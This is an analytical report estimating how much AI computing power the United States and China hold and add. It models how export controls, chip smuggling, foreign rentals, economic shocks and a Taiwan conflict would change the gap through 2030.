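Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. Google alone owned about 25%. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records and domestic production that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

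The 5% covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that Chinese companies bought legally. The 10% covers chips located in China, so it can also include chips from other Chinese designers and smuggled chips that appear in customs records, such as servers from Malaysia. The two American shares are almost equal by coincidence. The 72% covers chips inside the United States, whoever owns them, while Epoch AI's 71% covers chips that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own anywhere in the world.

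ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e is higher still because it includes rented chips. Adding its components one at a time and dividing the running totals by world sales of about 20 million H100e through 2025 roughly reproduces both of Epoch AI's shares.

| Component in ChinaTalk's count | H100e | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 1.16 million | 6% |
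| Chips from other Chinese designers | 0.20 million | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's 5%, and the third is close to its 10%. Using Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling would raise the third row to 2.0 million, exactly 10%. The periods don't quite match, since Epoch AI's 10% also covers chips sold in 2026.

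China's government counted 1.59 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing power in the country at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, and official Chinese figures count operations on 16-bit numbers (Tao, *China's AI compute centers*, 2025). An H100 performs 0.989 PFLOPS, so the total is about 1.6 million H100e. This is between the second and third rows of the table, as expected if the government counted chips inside China but missed some of the smuggled ones.

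ChinaTalk also published a second estimate of 2.8 million, which Nick Corvino based on how much computing China's AI services need. Serving users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. If those chips are busy 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 of them, plus 128,000 for training. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all Chinese chips are in use at any moment, which multiplies the total by five. Corvino considers 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a range of 1.9 million to 5.6 million, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence for either. An 80% idle rate is also hard to reconcile with a chip shortage, unless many of the idle chips sit in small or badly run data centres.

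China's total compute has grown a lot in 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it at 4.6 million H100e in October, including about a million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Smuggled chips supplied about a fifth of the total, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points to a higher total of about 6 million in November. It estimates that Chinese companies rent 1.2 million H100e in clusters large enough to train leading models, and that rentals make up roughly a fifth of China's compute.

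*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives an older estimate of the gap, about fivefold. In its dataset of large computing clusters, the United States had about 75% of the performance and China 15%. Researchers can only include clusters they know about, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat such data on China as lower bounds. China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% or 5% therefore reflects both a real change and a change in what researchers count.

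### Chips added in 2026

The gap in compute added each year is wider than the gap in total compute. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were new that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 will be about 33 million H100e. That total is plausible, since Nvidia should supply 23 million of it and shipments of Google's own chips reached 2 million in the third quarter alone. If the five large American companies buy 71% of new compute, their share of the existing total, they will add about 24 million H100e.

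No comparable figure exists for China, but the estimates for each route give a rough total.

| Source of Chinese compute in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese designers, if Huawei makes 80% | 220,000 |
| Licensed H200s sold by Nvidia | about 100,000 |
| Graphics cards just under the export limits | about 150,000 |
| Smuggled chips, if as many as in 2025 | 480,000 |
| Total bought | 1.83 million |
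| Growth in data centres abroad with probable Chinese tenants, January to October | 700,000 |
| Total including rentals | 2.53 million |

The graphics card entry covers the million or more cards that Chinese companies have bought this year, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, at no more than 0.15 H100e each. Smuggling is the least certain entry. If it fell by a third in 2026, as the price increase suggests it might have, Chinese companies bought about 1.7 million H100e.

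A second official Chinese count supports the total. China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of September, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). That is about 1,000 EFLOPS more than at the end of 2025, a yearly rate of 1.35 million H100e, which matches the table's figure for purchases without smuggled chips. The two official numbers come from different institutions, which may count differently.

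American companies are adding about 13 times as much compute as Chinese companies buy, or 9 times as much if we include the compute that Chinese companies newly rent. At Tencent's price of about $7,000 a year per H100 equivalent, these rentals cost about $5 billion a year, less than 4% of China's AI capex.

The United States has less than 16 times China's total AI computing power, although 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, repeats the popular figure of roughly 16 times. Sixteen times the Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million H100e for China would be 74 million, and the whole world will have only about 53 million at the end of 2026. The 16-fold figure comes from the institute, which used it for the compute that goes into training models, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*.

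### What one developer can use

A developer trains models on its own share of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier, based on the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity that OpenAI disclosed. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million and Elon Musk's xAI 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI alone therefore had about 60% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates for all of China.

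Nobody has published similar estimates for Chinese developers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American companies so far. The best figures for the Chinese start-ups come from reports of single clusters. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). At 0.5 H100e each, 160,000 of them would equal 80,000 H100e, a twenty-first of what OpenAI had in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that part of the site could start operating in late 2027 or early 2028.

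Huawei would struggle to fill this order, which equals half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Meituan, the food delivery company, says it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is technically plausible. If the accelerators were Huawei's 910C chips, the cluster was equivalent to about 38,000 H100s.

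ByteDance probably has far more compute. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor with Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance. If ByteDance took half of the 700,000 H100e that such sites added from January to October, it gained 350,000, about a fifth of OpenAI's 2025 total. ByteDance may use some of that compute to choose videos for TikTok users, not for AI models.

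Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia gives the clearest view of a large Chinese site. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI's researchers, who couldn't see the chips, estimated what was inside. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate the site's electricity use. They then used Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation, to estimate which chips were there. The 286 megawatts of cooling capacity they found, part of it in a building not yet in use, is consistent with the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts).

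Huawei's Horinger data centre has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together match the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s (81,000 H100e). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, after Huawei opens a building for 100,000 Ascend 950 chips (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026). Secret Chinese sites may be larger. Horinger's capacity also doesn't measure any one developer's compute, because the site belongs to Huawei.

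Electricity is not the main limit at these sites. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the new Horinger building, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would draw about 280 megawatts, less than a third of the roughly one gigawatt planned for its site. But Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as these chips, so a Chinese data centre has about 40% as much compute as an American one with the same power.

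For start-ups, the gap in money is large enough to explain most of the gap in compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 26 times the roughly $620 million that MiniMax and Zhipu together would have spent if they had kept up the pace in their listing documents all year. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as the two Chinese companies combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Private investment in AI was $286 billion in the United States in 2025, 23 times as much as in China, although that comparison leaves out much of China's state funding.

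### Splitting the gap into money and controls

The large platforms have more money, so it is less obvious how much of their compute gap comes from spending and how much from export controls. If Chinese and American companies could buy the same chips at the same prices, each side's share of new compute would roughly match its share of spending. The spending gap is therefore an estimate of the compute gap that would exist without controls, and the rest of the actual gap is a rough estimate of the controls' effect.

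Goldman Sachs expected Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend about $764 billion in 2026, according to Heffernan. Rhodium Group estimates spending on AI infrastructure in China at $139 billion.

- Spending: $764 billion ÷ $139 billion = 5.5
- Compute bought: 23.6 million H100e ÷ 1.83 million H100e = 12.9
- Left over: 12.9 ÷ 5.5 = 2.3

On these figures, American companies would add 5.5 times as much compute as Chinese ones even without controls, and the controls multiply that gap by about 2.3. The calculation excludes rented compute because rent mostly isn't capex. Using Goldman Sachs' spending figure of $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance alone would raise the spending ratio to 7.5, but those four companies don't buy all of China's chips.

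The same figures imply that American companies spend about $32,000 for each H100e, including buildings and power, and Chinese companies about $76,000. Epoch AI's estimated cost for the Horinger site, $6.4 billion, works out to $79,000 per H100e. This match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Epoch AI seems to have calculated the cost from its estimate of the site's power, at about $38 million per megawatt for every stage of construction.

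The controls look less important if one measures the gap as a difference instead of a ratio. At American prices, $139 billion would buy 4.3 million H100e, so the controls deprived China of about 2.5 million H100e this year, more than it actually bought. But American companies are adding 22 million more H100e than Chinese ones, and free trade would close only about 11% of that gap.

### How far the split holds up

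The biggest weakness of the split is that the controls also shrink Chinese budgets, so they cause some of the 5.5 attributed to budgets. Two figures can be used to estimate roughly how much.

ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without action, according to ChinaTalk. With buildings and power, these chips would have cost about $57 billion. Inside China, demand for AI compute was 417% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while supply was 128% higher, according to a state-backed institute cited in Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026). If demand and supply were equal a year earlier, demand was 2.3 times supply by that quarter.

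| Chinese spending without controls | Amount | Gap from money | Gap from controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated for 2026 | $139 billion | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Plus the data centres in Southeast Asia | $196 billion | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Enough to meet all the demand | $315 billion | 2.4 | 5.3 |

The third row is hard to believe. Chinese companies would have to find another $176 billion a year, but Tencent and Alibaba already spend more cash than they earn, and much of the demand comes from users who pay little or nothing. The second row is possible but probably too high for a single year, since ByteDance and Alibaba may have asked for more than they needed. Money therefore probably accounts for a gap of 4 to 5.5 times, and the controls multiply that by 2.3 to 3.3.

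Beijing is responsible for part of the gap that the split attributes to the controls, because Chinese companies would not buy freely even if Washington let them. If the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had gone into use on the mainland, Chinese purchases would have reached 2.4 million H100e and the gap in additions would have fallen from 13 times to just under 10 times. Beijing also wants Chinese suppliers to provide at least 80% of the chips and similar technology in its five-year data centre plan, according to Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026).

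Chinese data centres are cheaper to build because labour, components and construction cost less and the state subsidises them. If everything except the chips cost a fifth less in China, the same budget would buy about 10% more compute. But American companies save money by designing some of their own chips, which make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e. Chinese companies buying only H200s would pay about $51,000 per H100e, including buildings and power, so $139 billion would buy 2.7 million H100e. Unlimited access to H200s would narrow the gap in additions only to a factor of about 9. To narrow it to 5.5, China would need newer chips that do more computing per dollar.

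The American figure also includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, while Rhodium's covers only AI infrastructure. If a fifth of American capex went on other things, the gap from money would be 4.4 and the gap from controls 2.9. Companies also spend on buildings before the chips that will fill them. But spending has grown at similar rates in both countries this year, about 76% for the American companies and more than 80% for the Chinese ones, so this delay affects both sides about equally.

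Controls also reduce AI revenue, as they did for Tencent's cloud business in 2025, but the direct effect on budgets is small. Even if the shortage halved the revenue of China's six leading AI companies, the lost $11 billion would equal only 8% of Chinese AI capex. The indirect effect could be larger for start-ups, because investors fund them based on expected growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which let it rent far more compute. No Chinese start-up has enough chips to serve customers on that scale.

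Free trade would not immediately increase the supply of chips. Chip production already limits how much American companies can build, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). If Chinese companies could bid for the same output, they would take some chips from American buyers and push up prices for everyone. The compute gap would still end up near the ratio of the two countries' spending, but China would get fewer than the 4.3 million H100e that $139 billion buys at today's American prices. The Institute for Progress argues that the United States loses more compute than China gains from each H200 it exports, because the same factories could make newer and faster chips for American customers.

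## The compute gap under different economic scenarios

The compute gap in 2030 will depend on how much companies in both countries spend, on the export controls, and on how many chips Chinese factories can make. The model below combines published estimates of these with several guesses. Its results are rough arithmetic, not a forecast, and are most useful for comparing how much each input matters.

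### How the model works

Each country starts with the compute it will have at the end of 2026 and adds chips every year until 2030. Chinese companies get theirs through several routes, and extra money helps more on some routes than on others:

Chinese compute in 2030 = K + sum of (A × f^r) over all routes and years + L × f^r

- K is the compute inside China at the end of 2026.
- A is the compute that a route would add in one year if China's economy grew roughly on target.
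- L is the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad at the end of 2030. It counts once, because a company that stops paying loses it.
- f is spending relative to the on-target path, so 0.8 means 20% less.
- r is the response, roughly the percentage change in chips for each 1% change in spending.

The response, e/(1 + e) from the earlier calculation, is 0 when only supply limits purchases and 1 when only budgets do. At a response of 0.5, buyers who spend 20% less get 11% fewer chips (0.8^0.5 = 0.89). American compute follows the same formula with a single route. In the model, nobody retires old chips.

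| Input (million H100e) | Tight controls | Loosened controls | Response to spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute inside China, end of 2026 | 3.6 | 3.6 | – |
| Chinese-made chips in 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 | 1.1, 2.2, 5, 12 | the same | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Licensed imports in 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 | none | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.8 |
| Graphics cards just under the limits | 0.15 a year | 0.15 a year | 1 |
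| Smuggled chips | 0.3 a year | 0.3 a year | 0.5 |
| Compute rented abroad, end of 2030 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 if tight, 0.8 if loosened |
| American compute, end of 2026 | 38 | 38 | – |
| American additions in 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 | 50, 105, 160, 240 | the same | 0.8 |

### Where the inputs come from

The calculation adds the chips acquired in 2026 to the stocks at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also rent about 1.7 million H100 equivalents abroad. On these figures, the gap in total compute will be about 7x at the end of 2026, up from 5x a year earlier.

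Errors in these starting figures have little effect on the 2030 gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100e, a quarter less than the 20 million on which the estimates used here are based. If the American total at the end of 2025 were also a quarter smaller, the 2030 gap would shrink by less than 1%.

Growth in American compute matters far more. According to Epoch AI, compute sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia alone rises from 23 million H100e this year to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year. The model applies that rate to American additions until 2028, then assumes 1.5-fold growth, on the guess that power and financing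 will become harder to expand.

For Chinese-made chips, the model uses Epoch AI's figures for Huawei, which are 1.4 million H100e in 2028 and 8 million in 2030. The 2030 figure is the low end of what Huawei could make if China's memory factories reached 1.4 million wafers a month, but it is still generous because factories that reach this capacity only at the end of 2030 can't supply a full year of chips at that rate. To include other Chinese designers, the model assumes that Huawei makes 80% of the total in 2027 and 65% from 2028, its expected share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory. The model's response of chip output to investment comes from the earlier estimates that doubling investment would add almost nothing in 2027 and about 50% in 2030.

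A Chinese industry forecast for 2030 is much lower than the model's. China's AI computing power will grow about 42% a year, from 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026 to 10,524.3 EFLOPS in 2030, according to a report by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur cited in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. The 2026 figure equals 2.6 million H100e, close to the model's 2.7 million without smuggled chips. The 2030 figure equals 10.6 million, compared with about 23.6 million in the model, again without smuggled chips. IDC and Inspur may have expected Chinese memory production to grow more slowly than Epoch AI's calculation allows.

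### Tight and loosened controls

In the tight-controls scenario, BIS enforces the November rule on remote access and Nvidia's licensed sales stay halted. According to Hindustan Times, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, so the assumed amount of smuggling falls from about 480,000 H100e a year to 300,000. Rented compute falls from 1.7 million H100e to 0.5 million. Some rented compute would remain available under the exemption for recommender systems, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, thinks middlemen could lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

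The change is already affecting developers. Before the rule came out, Oracle dropped a deal to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent, reportedly for five years, according to ChinaTalk. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model was due in November but could slip into 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told the same outlet that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign compute.

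Looser controls are also possible. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, because a week after BIS issued it, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the text afterwards, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

In the loosened version, licensed imports start at 1 million H200s, which the Institute for Progress estimates is the most the January 2026 rule could permit. Imports then double every year as Washington allows newer chips and Beijing lets them in. The institute calculated that a million H200s would be about four times China's own 2026 output, but the two would be roughly equal under Epoch AI's later and higher estimate for Huawei.

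For rented compute, the model uses the institute's forecast of 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2027, which ServerNews reported and which predates the November rule. It then assumes growth to 8 million by 2030, which is probably too high. Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Chinese cloud companies to lease nearly 4 gigawatts abroad by 2029. At the compute per watt of OpenAI's 2025 data centres, that would power about 3.6 million H100e, compared with 5.7 million in the model for 2029, though newer chips would provide more compute for the same power.

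Two outside forecasts roughly match the two versions. The institute expected China to have 8.8 million H100e in total at the end of 2027, compared with 9.0 million in the loosened version. UBS estimates that domestic chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028. Domestic chipmakers supply 83% of that year's additions inside China in the tight version and 47% in the loosened version.

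### The path if China grows on target

| End of year | American compute (million H100e) | Chinese compute, tight | Gap, tight | Chinese compute, loosened | Gap, loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38 | 5.3 | 7 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 2027 | 88 | 5.7 | 16 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 2028 | 193 | 8.3 | 23 | 14.8 | 13 |
| 2029 | 353 | 13.8 | 26 | 26.0 | 14 |
| 2030 | 593 | 26.2 | 23 | 48.7 | 12 |

The gap widens under both versions, because American compute additions more than double each year until 2028 while Chinese factories are still short of memory. Under tight controls, China's total compute hardly grows in 2027 because lost rentals cancel out most of the new chips. The gap starts to narrow in 2030 only because Chinese chip production more than doubles that year.

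### Five economic cases

The model covers five cases under each version of the controls. The sizes of the shocks are assumptions, some of them guided by evidence about China's economy and the chip buyers' accounts.

| Case | Chinese buyers' spending | Chinese chipmakers' investment | What a Chinese budget buys abroad | American spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth near the target | – | – | – | – |
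| Long stagnation with falling prices | −20% | −10% | – | – |
| Financial crisis with a weaker yuan | −40% | −25% | −15% | – |
| Strong recovery | +30% | +20% | – | – |
| Fall in American AI investment | −20% | −20% | +15% | −50% |

Growth near the target means about 4% a year, the IMF's projection for 2027. All changes are relative to this on-target path and last from 2027 to 2030.

Long stagnation means growth of about 1.5% a year, inside the range that Rhodium Group forecast for 2026. After four years, the economy would be about 9% smaller than on the 4% path. By the earlier arithmetic, a 5% loss of consumer revenue would cut the big platforms' capital spending by at most 10%, so a 9% loss would cut it by up to 18%. The model rounds this up to 20% because falling prices shrink revenue while debts stay the same. *China Bulletin* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises the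 US Congress on China, reported that unprofitable "zombie" companies, which are typical of such a slump, were still increasing. Chipmakers lose less because the state would protect them.

The financial crisis scenario is a stress test in which spending falls 40%, twice as far as in the stagnation scenario, and the yuan loses 15% of its dollar value. Buyers of imported, smuggled or rented chips then have 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 times as much to spend in dollars. A 40% cut across all buyers is a harsh assumption, since foreign income would protect ByteDance and banks would probably keep lending to Tencent. The strong recovery scenario is less extreme because several years of fast growth after a property slump would be unusual.

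The American case has become more plausible this autumn. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reported, and AI shares fell again on 4 December. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Investment does not necessarily fall when share prices do, and lower share prices matter less to companies that can pay for data centres from their earnings. In the model, American spending falls to half of its projected path.

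With a response of 0.8, American additions fall by 43%, so chip prices drop by about 13% and Chinese buyers can get 15% more chips abroad for the same money. Chinese spending also falls, because CXMT depends on the worldwide memory boom and Chinese start-ups depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI.

| Case | Chinese compute in 2030, tight (million H100e) | Gap, tight | Chinese compute in 2030, loosened | Gap, loosened |
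|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth near the target | 26 | 23 | 49 | 12 |
| Long stagnation with falling prices | 25 | 24 | 44 | 14 |
| Financial crisis with a weaker yuan | 23 | 26 | 36 | 17 |
| Strong recovery | 28 | 21 | 56 | 11 |
| Fall in American AI investment | 24 | 15 | 45 | 8 |

Under tight controls, the compute gap is 26 if China has an economic crisis and 21 if it has a boom. Economic conditions have a limited effect because about three quarters of China's compute in 2030 comes from its own factories, where more spending raises chip output slowly, and most of the rest is already installed. China can still buy graphics cards and smuggled chips, but together these add only 1.8 million H100e in four years.

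China's economy affects the compute gap more if export controls are loosened. The gap then ranges from 11 in a recovery to 17 in a crisis, because nearly half of China's compute comes from imports and rentals, which fall almost in proportion to buyers' budgets. Tight controls therefore make China's compute less sensitive to recessions, but only by keeping the total low. China would still have more compute in a crisis with loosened controls (36 million H100e) than in a boom under tight ones (28 million).

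The fall in American investment narrows the gap far more than any of the Chinese scenarios, even though it also hurts China. American companies would still add about 29 million H100e in 2027, more than in 2026, because their additions were set to grow so steeply. If their additions instead stayed at this year's 24 million, American compute would reach only 134 million H100e in 2030, and the gap under tight controls would fall to about sixfold.

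ChinaTalk measures the controls by how much later China reaches a given amount of compute than it otherwise would. It estimates that every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the November rule stops will delay China's compute for leading models by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. In the model, tight controls stop nearly 90% of the rentals that happen under loosened controls, which would mean a delay of about ten months by ChinaTalk's estimate. The model's delay at the end of 2028 is about 14 months, because it also includes the halt to licensed imports.

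By the end of 2030, tight controls delay China by about 12 months. A Chinese financial crisis adds about two and a half months to that delay. If the controls are loosened instead, the same crisis delays China by about six months.

### A break in trade

In a complete break in trade between the two countries, China would lose its imports, smuggled chips and foreign rentals at once. Under tight controls it would already have few of these, so the gap in 2030 would rise only from 23 to 25. The larger danger is to Chinese factories, which still use foreign machines and spare parts. If losing these cut their AI chip output by 30%, the gap would reach 33.

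*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that a full break with China would also cost US firms about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year, while mainland Chinese firms would gain only about $9 billion. Long favors minimal export controls, but the small Chinese gain doesn't support the claim that a break would quickly make China's chip industry much larger. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were only $2.4 billion last quarter, so most of the American loss would probably fall on makers of other kinds of chips. The AI chips that American companies buy depend more on factories in Taiwan.

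### A conflict over Taiwan

A conflict over Taiwan could change the compute gap more than any of the scenarios for China's economy, because TSMC makes most of the chips that American AI companies use. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a US-China war over the island would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output, although it did not think war was imminent. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concluded that a severe chip disruption would hit the American economy immediately and that there were generally no good ways to respond.

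Estimates of how long the disruption would last differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post that describes itself as mostly speculation, cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

Suppose a conflict begins in January 2028, American companies get chips at a tenth of the planned rate for 20 months, and supply then returns to the 2027 rate. The companies would add 10 million H100e in 2028, 24 million in 2029 and 50 million in 2030, for a total of 172 million instead of 593 million. China would lose all the compute it buys or rents abroad, so the gap would depend on how much its own factories could still produce.

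| Chinese factories from 2028 | Chinese compute in 2030 (million H100e) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Produce as planned | 24 | 7 |
| Produce half as much | 15 | 12 |
| Lose as large a share as American supply | 8 | 21 |

In all three rows the gap is smaller than the peacetime gap of 23, because most American compute in 2030 would come from chips that TSMC has not made yet. If neither country could add any chips after 2027, the gap would be about 17. China would gain relative to the US, but both countries would have far less compute than planned.

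Some evidence supports the bottom row. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and modelled both a Taiwan shock and a decoupling. The figure covers whole economies, so it can't be applied directly to AI chips, but it is evidence against the idea that China would come through a chip war unharmed while the United States suffered.

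Some Chinese-designed AI chips may also come from foreign factories. TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu after the November rule ended a self-certification system for chipmakers, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. If those shipments included data centre chips, China has fewer domestically made AI chips, in both war and peace, than assumed in the model.

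### How the results compare with published forecasts

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected the United States to keep about five times as much AI compute as China through 2027. The model gives a ratio of 10 to 16 at the end of that year, which is higher mainly because of the American boom. The group assumed that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips and paid about 60% more for compute. In 2026 American companies spend more than five times as much as Chinese ones, and Chinese companies pay more than twice as much for each H100e.

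The group also expected China to start concentrating its chips in 2026, until a single national project controlled 10% of the world's compute. That share is now about 5.3 million H100e, which equals all the compute that Chinese companies own and rent. To reach it, China would have to take chips away from ByteDance's video feeds and Alibaba's cloud customers.

AI Futures Project thought that enforcement of the controls could decide whether America's lead shrank to near zero by 2030 or lasted beyond 2035. Enforcement also matters in the model, but the compute gap in 2030 is still 12 even with loosened controls. America's lead in AI models could vanish without the compute gap closing if Chinese developers copied American methods.

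*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 14.3 million American accelerators and 4.6 million Chinese ones at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. These figures count chips regardless of speed. The Chinese total includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, which together have the computing power of only about 0.3 million H100s, so the gap in compute was larger, as CSIS notes.

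Its main argument is that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese developer can gather enough chips to match an American one. The model's results partly support this. China would have 23 million H100e in 2030 even after a financial crisis under tight controls, and CSIS cites estimates that training one leading model may take millions of chips by then. A national shortage therefore wouldn't prevent such a training run if one developer could get a large enough share of the chips. That is harder in a slump, which hurts start-ups such as Moonshot much more than it hurts the platforms.

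Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible outcomes. If Washington closes the loopholes in its controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028. If it does not, China is only a few months behind. Anthropic cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the restrictions tighten. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls, but this figure is more cautious than the model's estimates under tight controls, which are 16 times in 2027 and 23 times in 2028.

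A larger compute gap doesn't produce a proportionally larger lead in models. Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress analysis in which a 16-fold advantage in training compute implies a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

A sixteen-fold compute gap is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of time to the American lead, it adds a little over three months, before accounting for distillation. Tight export controls would then lengthen the lead in 2030 by about three months compared with loosened ones, a fall in American investment would shorten it by two months, and a Chinese financial crisis would lengthen it by less than three weeks. This conversion is crude because a country's total compute differs from the compute its developers train with, but the ratio between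 the effects does not depend on how many months each doubling adds.

### Which input moves the gap most

The economic cases combine several changes, so the table below changes one input at a time. The starting point is tight controls and Chinese growth near the target, which give a gap of 23 in 2030.

| Change | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|
| American additions grow 2.5-fold every year | 60 |
| American additions grow 1.5-fold every year | 13 |
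| Compute inside China follows the IDC and Inspur forecast | 45 |
| Huawei makes 15 million H100e in 2030 (Epoch AI's optimistic case) | 15 |
| Washington and Beijing loosen controls on imports and rentals | 12 |
| American spending halves, China unchanged | 14 |
| All Chinese spending halves | 30 |
| All Chinese spending doubles | 17 |

The growth of American compute affects the compute gap most, followed by the output of Chinese factories. Both matter more than the controls on imports and rentals, though controls on machines and memory are a large part of why Chinese factories make so few chips. The IDC and Inspur row also includes smuggled and rented chips, which their forecast probably leaves out.

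A change in Chinese spending affects the gap less than a change of the same size in American spending. Halving Chinese spending widens the gap by about a third, while halving American spending narrows it by about 40%. Chinese spending is also much less likely to halve, because consumer revenue would have to fall by about 25% with no extra borrowing. In the long stagnation, the most likely bad outcome, the gap rises only from 23 to 24.

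China's economy has little effect on the compute gap when the gap is measured as a difference instead of a ratio. In every scenario where American spending stays on its path, American companies would have at least 537 million H100e more than Chinese companies. The best and worst Chinese outcomes differ by about 20 million H100e under loosened controls or 5 million under tight ones.

### What would reverse the ranking

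Chinese growth could still matter more than American spending or the controls under certain conditions, most likely if a crisis hurt chipmakers more than the model assumes. In the model, the state protects them, so their investment falls by only a quarter. If Beijing ran short of money or lost interest in protecting them, and investment fell by three quarters, the gap under tight controls would rise from 23 to 37. Halving American spending would change the gap by about as much in the opposite direction.

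The size of the investment cut matters more than how strongly Chinese factories' output responds to it. If every 1% of lost investment reduced output by 1% from 2027 onwards, the financial crisis would raise the gap only to 29. For the gap to change much more, investment would have to become much more productive and also either much scarcer or much more plentiful.

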